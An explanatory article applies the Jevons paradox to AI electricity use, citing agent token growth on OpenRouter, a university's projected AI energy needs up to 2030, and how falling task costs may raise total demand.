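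Total electricity use depends on the number of tasks and the energy each one uses. If a task takes a thirteenth of the energy it used to but people run 20 times as many, the total rises by about half. Economists call this kind of increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

Tom's Hardware reports that agents on OpenRouter used 14 times as many tokens in August 2026 as in February, while human use rose 2.8-fold. OpenRouter is only one platform, and the agents' electricity use must have grown less than their token use, because most of their tokens came from the cache. But their energy per token would have had to fall a long way in six months for their electricity use not to rise.

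Garland and Heneghan calculate that their university, with 20,000 students, uses about 17 megawatt-hours a year for AI in 2026 and would use 287 in the 2030 scenario with today's technology. Models and chips would have to become 17 times as efficient to keep the total at its 2026 level. An eightfold improvement, which other researchers consider possible, would leave the university using 36 megawatt-hours, about twice as much as now. They also cite the IEA's finding that electricity use at AI data centres rose even as the energy per task fell exceptionally fast.

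Cheaper tasks could create a lot of new demand in research. A laboratory that pays $100 for each attempt at a problem may try only the most promising idea. At $8 an attempt, it can try a dozen ideas even if most fail, as most of Epoch AI's attempts at Erdős's problems did. It may also spend the savings on longer attempts or a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of a programmer's work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the programmer, so many users have reason to buy more even at today's prices.

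Demand for any one kind of task has a limit. A laboratory has only so many ideas worth testing and people to check the results, and once it reaches that limit, greater efficiency reduces its electricity use. The industry as a whole doesn't seem to have reached its limit yet, since Epoch AI says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. While that lasts, a data centre owner who can serve twice as many agents with the same power will probably sell the extra capacity rather than use less electricity.
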